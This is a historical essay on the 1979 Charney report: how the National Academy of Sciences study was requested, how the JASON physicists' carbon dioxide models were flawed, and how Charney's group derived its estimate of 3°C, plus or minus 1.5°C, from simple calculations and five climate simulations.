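# The 1979 Charney Report, National Academy Assessments, and Why Machine-Intelligence Risk Had No Counterpart Before the 2020s

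## What is a national academy, and why was it asked about carbon dioxide in 1979?

The Charney report is the popular name for *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, a short study of global warming that the US National Academy of Sciences (NAS) issued in 1979. Jule Charney, an MIT meteorologist, chaired the nine-member group that wrote it after a five-day meeting that July. The report estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would eventually warm the Earth's surface by about 3°C, with a probable error of 1.5°C either way. Climate scientists still use the warming from doubled carbon dioxide as a measure, and the report's range for it lasted some four decades.

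The report is an assessment, a review in which a chosen group of experts judges what existing research supports, to inform people who must make decisions. Official bodies reviewed artificial intelligence more than once before the 2020s, but none assessed the danger from highly capable machines as Charney's group assessed warming. Part of the reason is how a question about the climate reached an academy and what the academy could do with it.

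### The academy and its committees

A national academy of sciences is a society of scientists who elect their own new members. Many countries have one, and some of these academies mainly award honours and publish journals. Congress chartered the American academy in 1863 as a private body whose members the government does not choose, but the charter requires it to investigate and report on any scientific subject when a government department asks.

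Most of that advice comes from the academy's operating arm, the National Research Council (NRC). The NRC recruits committees of unpaid experts, many of them not academy members, and gives them a paid staff. Its reports now appear under the name National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine.

An academy study usually starts with a letter. In January 1969, for example, Leland Haworth, director of the National Science Foundation, wrote to the chairman of the academy's Committee on Science and Public Policy to ask for an independent study of priorities in astronomy (National Research Council, 1971). The committee that took up the request was still at work two and a half years later. Before a committee begins, the project needs internal approval. The opening notice of *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (National Research Council, 1982), a sequel to Charney's report, says that the NRC's Governing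 Board approved the project. The board's members come from the councils of the academies of science and engineering and the Institute of Medicine. The committee then meets and writes, other scientists review the draft, and the academy sends the result to whoever asked for it.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), headed by the president's science adviser, advises the administration on science. Its director under President Jimmy Carter was the geophysicist Frank Press. In *A History of Unsustainability*, a doctoral thesis that draws on the office's records, Loetscher (2022) found that OSTP commissioned many of the academy's climate reports.

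JASON is an independent group of mostly academic physicists. Levy, in *Nathaniel Rich's Losing Earth and the Role of William Nierenberg*, dates it to 1960 and describes its members as a self-selected group of veterans of the wartime atomic bomb project and their students. Its founders thought the government needed independent advice. Much of its work was secret and for the military, but members began studying carbon dioxide in 1977 out of their own interest, with no sponsor, and published the result.

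### What the government already knew

Climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in the Earth's average surface temperature if the carbon dioxide in the air doubles and the planet warms until it again sends as much energy to space as it receives from the Sun. Because the oceans warm slowly, climate sensitivity alone does not predict the temperature in a particular year. That also depends on how much fuel people burn, how much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air and how long the oceans delay the warming. In *Charney's Puzzle* (2024), a draft chapter, the climate scientist James Hansen, whose model Charney's group consulted, calls the idea a thought experiment and starts it from the pre-industrial level of about 280 parts per million. The level in 1979 was about 334.

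Presidents had heard about the problem for years. In November 1965 Lyndon Johnson released *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment*, a report by the President's Science Advisory Committee, which advised the White House before OSTP existed. Most of it dealt with ordinary pollution, but it included a study of carbon dioxide by a group under the oceanographer Roger Revelle. Revelle's group expected the amount of carbon dioxide in the air to rise by about a quarter by 2000, and thought this might be enough to change the climate measurably. As a remedy, they considered scattering reflective particles on the sea, but they did not propose burning less fuel.

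Revelle also chaired the academy panel that wrote *Energy and Climate*, published in 1977. The panel considered several ways that energy use might change the climate, including the heat and soot from power stations, and ruled out all but carbon dioxide. Direct heat from energy use would raise the global average temperature by no more than 0.5°C over the next few centuries, and soot falls out of the lower air within weeks. Carbon dioxide lasts much longer. The panel's summary, *Overview and Recommendations*, estimated that the effects of one century of fossil fuel use would take a millennium to dissipate, so a society that waited to feel the change before acting would already be committed to it.

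The panel's figures illustrate climate sensitivity, the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide. The best computer model then available, by Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald, projected that a doubling would warm the middle latitudes by 2–3°C and the polar regions by three or four times as much. The panel assumed each further doubling would add another 2–3°C. It thought carbon dioxide could plausibly rise fourfold to eightfold by 2150–2200. Those two or three doublings would imply 4–9°C of warming, and the panel itself wrote of more than 6°C. However, it recommended a worldwide research programme and new institutions to run it, and wrote that the world might have to reverse the growth of fossil fuel use if further work confirmed the danger.

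Press had sent the president a similar warning before the academy published. In a memorandum of 7 July 1977, *Release of Fossil CO2 and the Possibility of a Catastrophic Climate Change* (Press 1977), he told Carter that carbon dioxide might reach one and a half to two times its pre-industrial level within 60 years and warm the world by 0.5°C to 5°C. He called the possible effects catastrophic, and the hypothesis serious enough for a response "neither complacent nor panicky". He advised against any emergency limit on fossil fuels, but wrote that the country should prepare to use more nuclear power and fund research on solar and other renewable energy as insurance.

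An estimate of 0.5°C to 5°C was too wide for a president to do much with. Warming of 0.5°C would be a matter for specialists, but 5°C, by Press's own comparison, exceeds the normal swing between an ice age and a warm period. Nobody in authority had yet told the president which part of the range to believe.

### Liquid fuel from coal

For two years the advice could be set aside, but then changes in energy policy made it hard to ignore. Carter wanted the country off Middle Eastern oil, and in a televised address in April 1977 he had called for a shift to "plentiful coal". Some scientists had seen this coming. In a March 1975 letter that the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reproduces, Michael MacCracken of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory complained that federal energy officials and utility executives were promoting coal as the country's main energy source for a century and paying too little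 attention to carbon dioxide. In 1979 the reactor accident at Three Mile Island made nuclear power, the alternative Press had favoured, much less appealing.

That July Carter proposed an $88 billion programme to make synthetic liquid fuel from coal and oil shale. Factories get most of the energy to turn the solid into a liquid from fossil fuel, and drivers then burn the liquid, so each unit of useful energy releases more carbon dioxide than it would from ordinary oil. Once a government has paid for the plants, it also has a strong reason to run them for decades.

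People disagreed about how much one American programme would matter. Ruth Clusen, the assistant secretary for the environment, had suggested that one to two million barrels a day would add only about 1 per cent to the world's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990, and that this was insignificant. George Woodwell, an ecologist at Woods Hole in Massachusetts, replied in October 1979 that the analysis gave no basis for aggravating the problem. Both had a point. The increase was small compared with world emissions, but the same would be true of almost any single national decision, so Clusen's reasoning would also excuse the next increase.

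### The request

In the report's foreword, Verner Suomi, chairman of the NRC's Climate Research Board, wrote that OSTP had requested an independent critical assessment of the existing studies and of how much certainty their results deserved. Charney likewise wrote in the preface that OSTP's director made the request and the academy's president then convened a study group under the board. Barbat (1979) gave a similar account in *CO2 Newsletter, Vol. 1, no. 2*, reporting that the academy had acted at Press's request and had picked experts with little previous involvement in carbon dioxide studies so that they could judge the forecasts impartially.

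Nathaniel Rich's *Losing Earth* (*New York Times Magazine*, 2018) recounts the events behind the request. Rafe Pomerance, a lobbyist at the environmental group Friends of the Earth, came across a government paper that mentioned "significant and damaging" changes to the atmosphere within two or three decades. He contacted Gordon MacDonald, the geophysicist who had led JASON's carbon dioxide study. The Pulitzer Center's *Losing Earth Full Text Summary* dates this to spring 1979 in its heading but to spring 1977 in its first sentence; 1979 fits better because the approach to Press followed within weeks. Press wrote to the academy's president, Philip Handler, on 22 May to ask for a full assessment, according to a passage reprinted in *May 22, 1979* (2026), an entry on the climate-history website All Our Yesterdays. Charney's group would then judge whether MacDonald's alarm was justified. The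 historians Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell similarly hold that Press wanted a second opinion on JASON, whose physicists had estimated 2–3°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide.

Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel (2010), in *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy*, give a different account, in which Press plays no part. They begin with an article that MacDonald wrote for the *Washington Post* in 1979 against subsidies for synthetic fuels. In their account, Senator Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut, whom the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, had recently warned about the same problem, noticed the article and asked Handler for scientific guidance. Because the matter seemed urgent, Robert White, whom they identify as chairman of the NRC, went straight to Charney, who arranged a quick study to follow the summer meeting of the Climate Research Board.

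Carter announced his $88 billion programme on 15 July, so it cannot have prompted Press's letter of 22 May, although synthetic fuels had been under discussion since the Nixon years. The group met on 23 July. If MacDonald's article responded to Carter's announcement, then the article, Ribicoff's request, White's call and Charney's recruiting all had to fit into about eight days. It is more likely that the article came earlier. MacDonald also wrote to Handler, urging that the country understand the long-term consequences before it spent heavily on synthetic fuel, but that letter was dated 7 August, after the meeting.

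The 1979 documents are better evidence of who asked for the study, because Suomi and Charney had just finished it and had no evident reason to misname their client. Nierenberg and colleagues base their account of Ribicoff's role on an article that Pomerance wrote years later. But they have the better evidence on how the study came together, because they cite the Climate Research Board's own records. At its meeting on 18 October, the board complained of the "hurried and irregular procedures" behind the study. It was also unhappy that people had read the study as its formal position, although Handler had attached disclaimers when he sent it out. The complaint about procedures makes sense if White had gone around the board. The two accounts are compatible, since the White House could have made a formal request in May while a senator added pressure. White could then have taken a shortcut to get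 an answer before the summer ended, as the study meeting began only 62 days after Press's letter.

The motive for the request is less certain. Suomi's wording stresses independence and degrees of certainty, which fits a request for a second opinion, but he referred to "a number of investigations", not just JASON's. There is also little sign that the White House was waiting anxiously for the report. When OSTP asked the NRC for a further study on 5 October, chiefly to learn how far off the problem was, it mentioned that it had not yet had a chance to examine Charney's.

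Gus Speth played a smaller part than his later prominence on the subject might suggest. He chaired the Council on Environmental Quality, another White House office. In July 1979 MacDonald, Revelle, Woodwell and the chemist Charles David Keeling sent the council their own statement on carbon dioxide, through a channel to the president that was separate from the academy's study and ran alongside it. The council later published *Global Energy Futures and the Carbon Dioxide Problem*, and Press objected angrily to a draft of it.

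The group was also less new to the subject than claimed. Suomi wrote that the academy had reached outside the board's membership in the hope of finding unbiased viewpoints, but Nierenberg and colleagues describe Charney as a member of the board. Bert Bolin of Stockholm, another of the nine, was lead author of a carbon cycle review that the group used as a source. Hansen recalls that Robert Dickinson, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, knew everything Hansen did about climate feedbacks, and much more. The group understood the problem well, and was independent in that most of the models under review were other people's.

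Press had asked for a full assessment, and the charge ended with an instruction to summarise the whole "carbon dioxide/climate issue for the benefit of policymakers". Hansen reads that as a licence to advise on energy policy, and he wonders whether the scientists should have used it. In 1977 Revelle's panel had set out four questions: how much carbon dioxide to expect, what it would do to the climate, what that would do to people, and what anyone could do about it. Charney's group took up only the climate question and treated future carbon dioxide levels as given. In his preface Charney wrote that the group did not consider itself competent to predict the workings of human society, and that an international committee had recently reviewed the biology. Nierenberg and colleagues attributed the choice to lack of time. At Woods Hole the group asked how well anyone could project the climate if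 carbon dioxide rose on a known schedule, a question that physicists and meteorologists could hope to answer in a week.

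## What did the JASON physicists find, and why was a second opinion wanted?

*The Long Term Impact of Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide on Climate* (MacDonald, Abarbanel and colleagues, 1979) projected that carbon dioxide would double by about 2035 and that the world would be 2–3°C warmer by the middle of the twenty-first century. The report is dated April 1979, a few weeks before Frank Press wrote to the academy and three months before Charney's group met to judge it along with other studies. The eleven JASON members had built their own models instead of borrowing those of climate scientists. The quality of those models helps explain why Press might have wanted another opinion, and it determines how much it meant that Charney's group arrived at a similar temperature.

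### Who wrote it, and for whom

Gordon MacDonald, a geophysicist, chaired the study. Two of his ten co-authors had relevant experience. The oceanographer Walter Munk had published a well-known model of ocean mixing, and Joseph Chamberlain had just written a textbook on planetary atmospheres. Most of the rest were physicists new to the subject. In their acknowledgements they thanked fifteen specialists and wrote that each knew far more about the field than they did. Wallace Broecker and Hans Oeschger had introduced them to the ocean's part in the carbon cycle. Stephen Schneider, Lawrence Gates and Gerald North had explained how hard it is to model the atmosphere over long periods, which persuaded the physicists to go back to basic principles. The physicists had also hoped to show that biology did not matter, until three biologists convinced them that plants and soils were critical. Gates later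 advised Charney's group too, so the second opinion was not wholly independent of the first.

It is less clear whether anyone commissioned the work. According to Levy, the study had no sponsor, but its title page reads "Prepared for: U.S. Department of Energy" and gives a contract number. The government's catalogue record, *Long term impact of atmospheric carbon dioxide on climate*, has the same contract number and names SRI International, which issued the report, as the research organisation, but lists no sponsor. Both versions could be true if the physicists chose the subject and the department paid for it under an existing contract. The report's last chapter criticises the priorities and management of a plan for carbon dioxide research, which would be useful mainly to an agency that funds research. According to the Pulitzer Center, the report was written in 1977 and 1978, so the department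 could have become involved after the work began.

### When carbon dioxide would double

MacDonald and his colleagues started with the carbon released by burning fuel, which was about 5.5 billion tonnes in 1978 and had grown by about 4.3 per cent a year for three decades. The atmosphere then held about 700 billion tonnes of carbon, at a carbon dioxide concentration of 332 parts per million. Because roughly half of emissions stayed in the air, doubling that amount would take about 1,400 billion tonnes more. If emissions kept growing at 4.3 per cent a year, the doubling would come in the mid-2030s. It would come in 2050 if they grew at 3 per cent from the start, and in 2060 if growth stayed at 4.3 per cent until 2000 and then fell to 1 per cent.

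The kind of fuel also mattered. Coal releases about a quarter more carbon than oil for the same heat, and MacDonald and colleagues estimated that synthetic fuel made from coal would release one and a half to two times as much as oil. They thought the doubling could come sooner if the use of synthetic fuel grew faster than the use of oil and gas.

The physicists were much less sure why half of the carbon left the air. Most scientists thought the oceans absorbed it. But the surface layer of the ocean, about 75 metres deep, soon comes into balance with the air and can then absorb little more until fresh water from below replaces it. Munk and two colleagues modelled the ocean as a set of pipes, in which cold water sinks near Antarctica and in the Norwegian Sea and spreads out at depth. Munk's earlier model had considered only the deepest of these flows, and he suspected that it had left out important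 ones. Even on generous assumptions, however, the new model left about 80 per cent of the carbon in the air, while measurements showed about 50 per cent. The date of 2035 therefore depended on an observed fraction that nobody in the group could explain and that might change.

### Three estimates of the warming

The Earth loses heat as infrared radiation. Carbon dioxide and water vapour absorb some of it, so the surface has to be warmer than it would be without them for enough energy to escape. The JASON group calculated the effect of doubling carbon dioxide in three ways.

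Chamberlain treated the atmosphere as "grey", meaning that it absorbs every infrared wavelength equally well. A single number, the opacity τ, then represents all the greenhouse gases, and the surface temperature T_s follows from

T_s⁴ = T_e⁴ (1 + ¾τ)

where T_e is the temperature at which the Earth must radiate to balance the sunlight it absorbs, about 257 kelvin. Chamberlain added up the absorption by water vapour, carbon dioxide and ozone and obtained an opacity of 0.748. This gives a surface temperature of 287 kelvin, or 14°C, which is close to the real average, though he thought the match was probably luck. Doubling the carbon dioxide raised the opacity enough to warm the surface by 2.8°C. He kept the amount of water vapour constant.

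John Vesecky divided the infrared spectrum into nine bands according to which gas absorbs in each. Where a gas absorbs strongly, radiation escapes to space only from high in the atmosphere, where the air is usually colder and radiates less. In the middle of carbon dioxide's strongest band, at a wavelength of about 15 micrometres, radiation already escapes from a height where temperature hardly changes with altitude, so adding gas makes almost no difference there. The effect of doubling carbon dioxide comes from the edges of that band and from weaker bands near 10 micrometres. Vesecky compared his model with satellite measurements over the Sahara, the Mediterranean and Antarctica and found reasonable agreement.

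In the nine-band model, doubling carbon dioxide cut the heat leaving the Earth by 3.1 per cent, from 249 to about 241 watts per square metre, and the surface had to warm by 3.8°C to restore it. Vesecky assumed that relative humidity stayed at 50 per cent. Under this assumption, water vapour increased with temperature, because warm air can hold more moisture, and added to the warming. The estimated warming was 4.3°C if relative humidity rose to 60 per cent and 2.8°C if it fell to 40 per cent.

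Henry Abarbanel's JASON Climate Model produced the lowest estimate, 2.4°C. It describes the Earth by latitude alone. At each latitude, the sunlight absorbed must equal the heat radiated to space plus the heat that winds and ocean currents carry towards the pole. For the radiated heat, Abarbanel used a formula that agrees well with satellite data, 211.2 + 1.55T watts per square metre, where T is the surface temperature in degrees Celsius. He adjusted the constant that set how fast heat flowed towards the pole until the model's temperature was −10°C at about 72° latitude, where he assumed permanent ice began.

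Doubling carbon dioxide changed the formula to 207.7 + 1.524T. For the Earth to radiate as much heat as before, its average temperature had to rise by about 2.4°C. The flow of heat between latitudes affects where the warming occurs but not this average. In the model the equator warmed by 0.7°C, while the poles warmed by 10–12°C because melting ice exposed a darker surface that absorbed more sunlight.

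The physicists listed many faults in this work. The JASON Climate Model did not deal properly with clouds, which reflect sunlight, or with the differences between the northern and southern hemispheres, and it assumed that ice responds instantly to temperature. Chamberlain thought that the response of water, as vapour, cloud and ice, might matter more than anything else, in which case "we do not even know the algebraic sign of the change". Oscar Rothaus warned that predictions from models of this type were highly suspect as long as modellers chose constants to match today's climate and could not derive them independently. He found that the same equations allowed a planet with ice at the equator and none at the poles, but only with a stronger sun. Simple models also reproduced present temperatures so well that matching them was little evidence that a more sophisticated model was better.

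### What the agreement was worth

Charney and colleagues used the JASON report as an example of how far a crude calculation can go wrong. They estimated that doubling carbon dioxide, with nothing else changing, would make the surface and lower atmosphere retain about 4 more watts per square metre. They judged JASON's value of 6 to 8 watts to be 1.5 to 2 times too large. Yet JASON's estimated warming of 2.4°C to 3.8°C included the 3°C that Charney's group chose.

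Vesecky had already noticed one reason for the excess. Water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb some of the same wavelengths at the edges of the 15-micrometre band. He had ignored the water vapour there, so he attributed to carbon dioxide the blocking of radiation that water vapour would have blocked anyway, and he called 3.8°C an overestimate. When he left out the carbon dioxide there instead, he got 1.4°C, which he regarded as an underestimate. He expected a better model to give about 3°C.

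The size of the warming depends on the heating and on how much more energy the Earth sheds for each degree it warms. Vesecky's model had a heating of nearly 8 watts and shed about 2 more watts per degree. With the heating that Charney's group calculated, it would have given a warming of about 2°C. Chamberlain's heating was also too large, but he left out the extra water vapour that a warmer atmosphere holds, so one error raised his estimate of 2.8°C and the other lowered it. Charney's group calculated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the surface by only 1°C if water vapour and everything else stayed the same.

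The JASON Climate Model does not seem to have had the same fault. At a global average of 15°C, the change in Abarbanel's formula gives a heating of about 4 watts, almost exactly the academy group's value. But this does not fit with the rest of the report. Chamberlain had worked out that his calculated change in opacity, put into a model like Abarbanel's, would warm the Earth by more than 5°C, about twice as much as in his own model. Abarbanel's numbers correspond to less than half that change in opacity. If he had used Chamberlain's value, the climate model's result would have differed from nearly everyone else's.

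The physicists thought a warming of about 3°C was more credible because two quite different methods gave similar results, 2.8°C and 3.8°C. This agreement was weak support, since Chamberlain's result relied on errors that partly cancelled and Vesecky's on a heating nearly double the correct value. None of the three models let clouds change as the Earth warmed, so a mistake about clouds would have affected all three without making them disagree. The models also did badly at predicting where the warming would occur. The more detailed models that Charney's group examined warmed the low latitudes by about 1.5–3°C and the polar regions by at most 4–8°C, so the JASON Climate Model had too little warming at the equator and too much at the poles.

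Still, the JASON work supported one part of the academy's finding. MacDonald pointed out, following Schneider, that different kinds of models gave similar averages, which suggested that the average depends mainly on the balance of energy entering and leaving the Earth rather than on the details of winds and weather. The JASON physicists, who were outsiders, had started from that balance and also found a warming of a few degrees. This was evidence against a negligible warming, but it could not show whether the right number was 2°C or 4°C. Charney's group therefore listed JASON's model among the simpler ones and based its own estimate mainly on the detailed ones.

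The following year, MacDonald, Abarbanel and colleagues (1980) revised JASON's work in *The Long Term Impacts of Increasing Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide Levels*. They kept Chamberlain's 2.8°C and reported that the nine-band model now agreed with it, though the climate model still gave 2.4°C. They widened the range of possible dates for a doubling of carbon dioxide to between 2020 and 2085, and considered 2030 to 2040 more reasonable. Freeman Dyson, who had commented on the draft of the first report, was now one of the fourteen authors.

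### What it advised

The 1979 report opens with the Soviet wheat failure of 1972 and the drought in the Sahel as examples of how a small shift in climate can upset the world's food supply. MacDonald expected longer growing seasons in some places and possibly "Dust Bowl" conditions in others. Polar warming worried him most. The glaciologist John Mercer had argued in 1978 that the West Antarctic ice sheet could break up quickly because it rests on ground below sea level. If it melted completely, the seas would rise by about five metres. MacDonald noted that the sheet might lose a third to a half of its volume within a century, although nobody knew how long the process would take.

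MacDonald's conclusions were milder than these warnings. He considered it highly probable that fuel use growing by 1 to 3 per cent a year would change the climate in the second half of the twenty-first century. Using more natural gas would give the world more time to move away from carbon fuels, and a large shift to nuclear or solar energy would postpone the change. New forests could store some carbon, but they would need too much land and water. Freezing the carbon dioxide from chimneys and dumping it in the deep ocean would cost more than switching to nuclear or solar power. He recommended a comprehensive research effort and the "continued attention of policy-makers", and noted that the main changes seemed to be at least 50 years away.

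Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel, in their 2010 history, quote the JASON report as advising against far-reaching action. The report's abstract and conclusions contain no such advice, but they do not call for limits on fossil fuels either, so a reader could take the report as an argument for waiting or for preparing. The members' views were clearer by August 1980, when six of them, including MacDonald and William Nierenberg, reviewed the Energy Department's research programme. They knew of nothing that would require large-scale government action in the next five to ten years, although they thought the long-term effects could be serious. They also wanted scarce money to go first to measurements and experiments, because no climate model had yet made a successful prediction.

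### Why the White House asked again

*A Question from the White House* agrees with Oreskes, Conway and Shindell that Press was reacting to JASON, and adds that the physicists' report had reached Carter's desk. It says Carter wanted to understand what the findings meant for policy, so he needed to know how far scientists trusted the models. The timing is consistent with Press reacting to JASON but does not prove it.

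If Press did read the report, he had good grounds for caution. It said that other people knew the field better and that it had not dealt adequately with clouds, and it gave three different temperatures. Press was a geophysicist, but he could not easily have spotted the error in the calculated heating, which Charney's group found by comparing the result with methods that specialists had spent two decades developing. Carter was about to commit the country to synthetic fuel, and because JASON was best known for advising on defence, people who disliked the report's conclusion could have dismissed it as the work of amateurs. To settle whether the numbers were right, Press needed people who had built climate models or knew their faults.

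## How did the Charney group arrive at 3°C, plus or minus 1.5°C?

The academy's study group met from 23 to 27 July 1979 at the academy's summer centre in Woods Hole, Massachusetts, and some members kept consulting one another in the following weeks. The group made a short calculation of roughly how large the warming should be, compared it with five computer simulations from two American laboratories, and then judged how far wrong the simulations might be. It ran no climate model of its own. Charney and colleagues set out these steps in a few pages, and a reader can check nearly all of them.

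### The group and its question

Jule Charney's eight colleagues fell roughly into two groups, atmospheric scientists and oceanographers. Akio Arakawa of the University of California, Los Angeles, had built models of the atmosphere, and in the preface Charney thanks him for carefully examining the computer results. Robert Dickinson and Cecil Leith came from the National Center for Atmospheric Research, Richard Goody from Harvard, and Bert Bolin from Stockholm. The three oceanographers were James Baker of the University of Washington, Henry Stommel of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution and Carl Wunsch of MIT. The list of Climate Research Board members at the front of the report includes Leith but not Charney, whom Nierenberg and colleagues counted as a member, or any of the other seven.

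The group's task was to identify the main premises behind current understanding, assess in numbers how adequate and how uncertain that knowledge was, and summarise it for policymakers.

In his foreword, Suomi wrote that a complete answer, covering fuel use, the fate of the carbon and the effects on society, would take a long time. He proposed to begin by asking how well anyone could project the climate's response if carbon dioxide were certain to increase on a known schedule.

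Because the group estimated how much the world would warm if carbon dioxide doubled, it could leave out economics, politics and most of biology. People who expected a shift to nuclear power and people who expected a century of coal could both accept the answer, since they disagreed only about whether the doubling would happen. But a president deciding about synthetic fuel also needed to know how likely the doubling was, which the estimate did not address.

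The group spent a short chapter on future carbon dioxide levels. If the use of fossil fuels went on growing by about 4 per cent a year, as it had until a few years earlier, carbon dioxide would double by about 2030. Growth of 2 per cent would delay the doubling by 15 to 20 years, and constant use would delay it until well into the twenty-second century. The group took these figures largely from existing work and did not re-examine the assumptions about the world economy. It concluded only that continued use of fossil fuels would certainly raise carbon dioxide considerably, and considered this enough reason to go on to study the climate.

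The group then simplified the problem further than Suomi had. Its estimate of 3°C is a climate sensitivity, the warming once the planet is again in balance, and does not specify when that warming will occur. Hansen suspects that Jimmy Carter and Frank Press were more interested in the next few decades, but he thinks Charney chose well. A forecast for particular decades would have depended on how quickly the ocean warms, which the group could estimate only roughly. Charney also treated the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica as fixed, which limited the question to processes that the models of 1979 could represent. The estimate in the academy's 1982 re-examination was again conditional on an assumption about carbon dioxide.

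### The calculation by hand

The group's simple estimate needs two quantities, the heating from doubled carbon dioxide, ΔQ, and the feedback parameter, λ, which is how many extra watts per square metre the Earth sheds for each degree it warms. The planet stops warming when the extra energy it sheds equals the extra energy it retains, so the warming is

ΔT = ΔQ / λ

The group estimated ΔQ at 4 watts per square metre and was fairly confident that this was accurate to within 25 per cent. Several calculation methods gave the same value, and researchers had tested those methods against laboratory measurements and satellite data.

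The hard part is estimating λ. For the simplest case, the group treated the Earth as a black body, an object that radiates as much as its temperature allows. A black body at temperature T radiates σT⁴, where σ is a physical constant, so each further degree adds 4σT³, which is λ in this case. At the Earth's radiating temperature of about 255 kelvin, λ is a little under 4 watts per square metre per degree, which the group rounded to 4. Dividing the 4 watts per square metre of heating from doubled CO₂ by this λ gives a warming of 1°C. Hansen now gives 1.2°C for the same case.

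However, warming also changes the Earth in ways that affect how much energy it sheds. The group assumed, as John Vesecky had for JASON, that relative humidity, the amount of water vapour as a share of the most the air can hold, would stay the same. Water vapour would then increase with temperature and absorb more infrared radiation, so each degree of warming would release less extra energy to space than it would from a dry planet. The added vapour also absorbs a little more sunlight, which strengthens the effect by about a tenth. Together these effects halve λ to about 2 and double the warming to 2°C. This value of λ came from models that treat the whole atmosphere as a single column of air, and the group thought it uncertain by at least 0.5.

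Melting snow and ice uncover darker land and sea, which adds a further feedback. Estimates of how much this reduces λ ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, and the group considered 0.3 likely. It therefore put λ at 1.7, plus or minus 0.8. Dividing 4 by 1.7 gives a warming of 2.4°C. The top of the range for λ, 2.5, gives 1.6°C, and the bottom, 0.9, gives 4.4°C, which the report gives as 4.5°C.

The uncertainty in λ is symmetric, but the resulting range of warming extends 0.8°C below the likely value and 2.1°C above it. The warming is inversely proportional to λ, so when λ is already small, a further small reduction increases the warming a great deal. As a result, anyone who combines several uncertain positive feedbacks will find high warming harder to rule out than low warming.

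The group did not explain how it combined the separate uncertainties in water vapour and ice to get 0.8, and it did not include the uncertainty in ΔQ. If ΔQ could be anywhere from 3 to 5 watts, the warming could be as low as 1.2°C or as high as 5.6°C, but only if both quantities were at the ends of their ranges at once.

Clouds were hard to fit into this scheme. They cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight and warm it by absorbing infrared radiation. Low clouds cool on balance, and high thin ones probably warm. The group calculated that a 1 per cent increase in clouds at all levels would cut absorbed sunlight by 0.9 watts and heat lost to space by 0.5 watts, a net cooling of 0.4 watts. If that happened as carbon dioxide doubled, the heating would fall from 4 watts to 3.6. But nobody knew whether warming would increase or reduce clouds, or at what heights, and the group thought that only a model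 of the whole circulation could give a trustworthy answer.

### The five simulations

A general circulation model (GCM) is a computer model that solves the equations of atmospheric motion on a three-dimensional grid. To estimate climate sensitivity, modellers usually run it once with present carbon dioxide and once with more, let each simulated climate settle, and compare the average temperatures.

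Charney's group used results from two laboratories. Syukuro Manabe and his colleagues at NOAA's Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory in Princeton produced the model runs the group called M1, M2 and M3. James Hansen's team at NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies in New York produced H1 and H2. The group also saw results from the British Meteorological Office but set them aside because the British modellers had fixed sea surface temperature and sea ice extent in advance, which tightly constrained the surface warming the group wanted to estimate.

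| Run | Planet | Seasons | Clouds respond to warming | Surface warming for doubled CO2 | What the group had in July 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Simplified part of one hemisphere | No | No | About 3°C | Published paper (1975) |
| M2 | Simplified part of one hemisphere | No | Yes | About 3°C | Manuscript before publication |
| M3 | Whole globe, real continents | Yes | No | About 2°C | Personal communication |
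| H1 | Whole globe, real continents | Yes | Yes | 3.5°C | Research proposal |
| H2 | Whole globe, real continents | No | Yes | 3.9°C | Personal communication |

M1 was the only one of the five that had been published. According to AIP, Manabe and his co-author Richard Wetherald warned readers that it was "not advisable to take too seriously" the particular numbers. The model represented the planet as a wedge 120 degrees wide, half land and half sea. The sea was a "swamp", a wet surface that supplied moisture but stored no heat.

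M3 was more realistic, with seasons, real continents and an ocean surface layer that stored heat, and it gave 2°C, 1°C less than M1 and M2. Part of the difference came from the southern hemisphere, which has less land that can lose its snow cover as the climate warms, and where Antarctica stays white regardless. Wetherald also got 2°C from a simplified planet with both hemispheres and seasons. So M1 and M2 gave 3°C partly because they modelled only the northern hemisphere and left out the seasons.

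Manabe's group had run M3 only with quadrupled carbon dioxide, so Charney's group halved the result to get 2°C for a doubling. Quadrupling is two doublings, and in M2, which the modellers had run both ways, a doubling gave about half the warming of a quadrupling. Charney's group noted in a footnote that the ice feedback in M3 may have differed between the two doublings, because the Arctic ice melted completely in summer with quadrupled carbon dioxide.

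### Why the group distrusted them

The group tried to work out why the models differed and in which direction each was wrong. Much of the argument concerned cumulus convection, the rising of warm moist air in towering clouds. These clouds are far smaller than a grid box, so the modellers had to represent them by a rule. In Manabe's models, air rose only where a layer was both saturated with water and unstable. In Hansen's, it could also rise through dry or stable layers, and it did not mix with the surrounding air. In reality, such mixing weakens a cloud and limits its height. Hansen's models therefore carried too much water vapour and cloud to high levels, where they warm the surface, and Manabe's carried too little.

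In a test that put Manabe's rule into a version of Hansen's model, with sea temperatures held fixed, much less moisture reached the upper air. Hansen passed the result to the group. It confirmed that the rule made a difference, but it did not show how much the rule affected surface temperature, because the sea temperatures could not change.

The other argument concerned ice. A model's largest warming should occur where melting darkens the surface most, so the location of the peak roughly indicates where the model puts the edge of its snow and ice. The peak was about 8°C at 83° north in M2, and about 10°C at both 60° north and 70° south in H2. (The main text gives 4°C to 8°C as the highest polar warming in all the models, which does not agree with the appendix.) From the locations of the peaks, the group inferred that the ice extended too far towards the equator in Hansen's model and not far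 enough in M1 and M2. Ice at lower latitudes reflects more sunlight, so its melting produces more warming. The group could not determine why the ice was misplaced, because the models differed in too many ways.

Hansen's models probably exaggerated the warming and Manabe's probably understated it, so the group treated the two sets of results as rough upper and lower bounds.

### From two bounds to a range

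The group started with a range of 2°C, from M3, to 3.5°C, from H1, which it considered more realistic than H2. It lowered the bottom of the range by only 0.5°C because it had found no evidence that clouds or anything else would offset much of the warming. It raised the top by 1°C because high clouds might well add to the warming. This gave a range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C, and the group put the most probable value near 3°C.

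The reasoning is weaker at the lower end than it looks. The argument about Manabe's misplaced ice applies to M1 and M2, which had produced 3°C, whereas the 2°C came from M3. The argument about convection does apply to M3, but Manabe's group had held the clouds fixed in that run, so it could not show how clouds would respond. The lower bound was half of an unpublished result, and the upper one came from a grant application. Charney and colleagues called the bounds "at best informed guesses".

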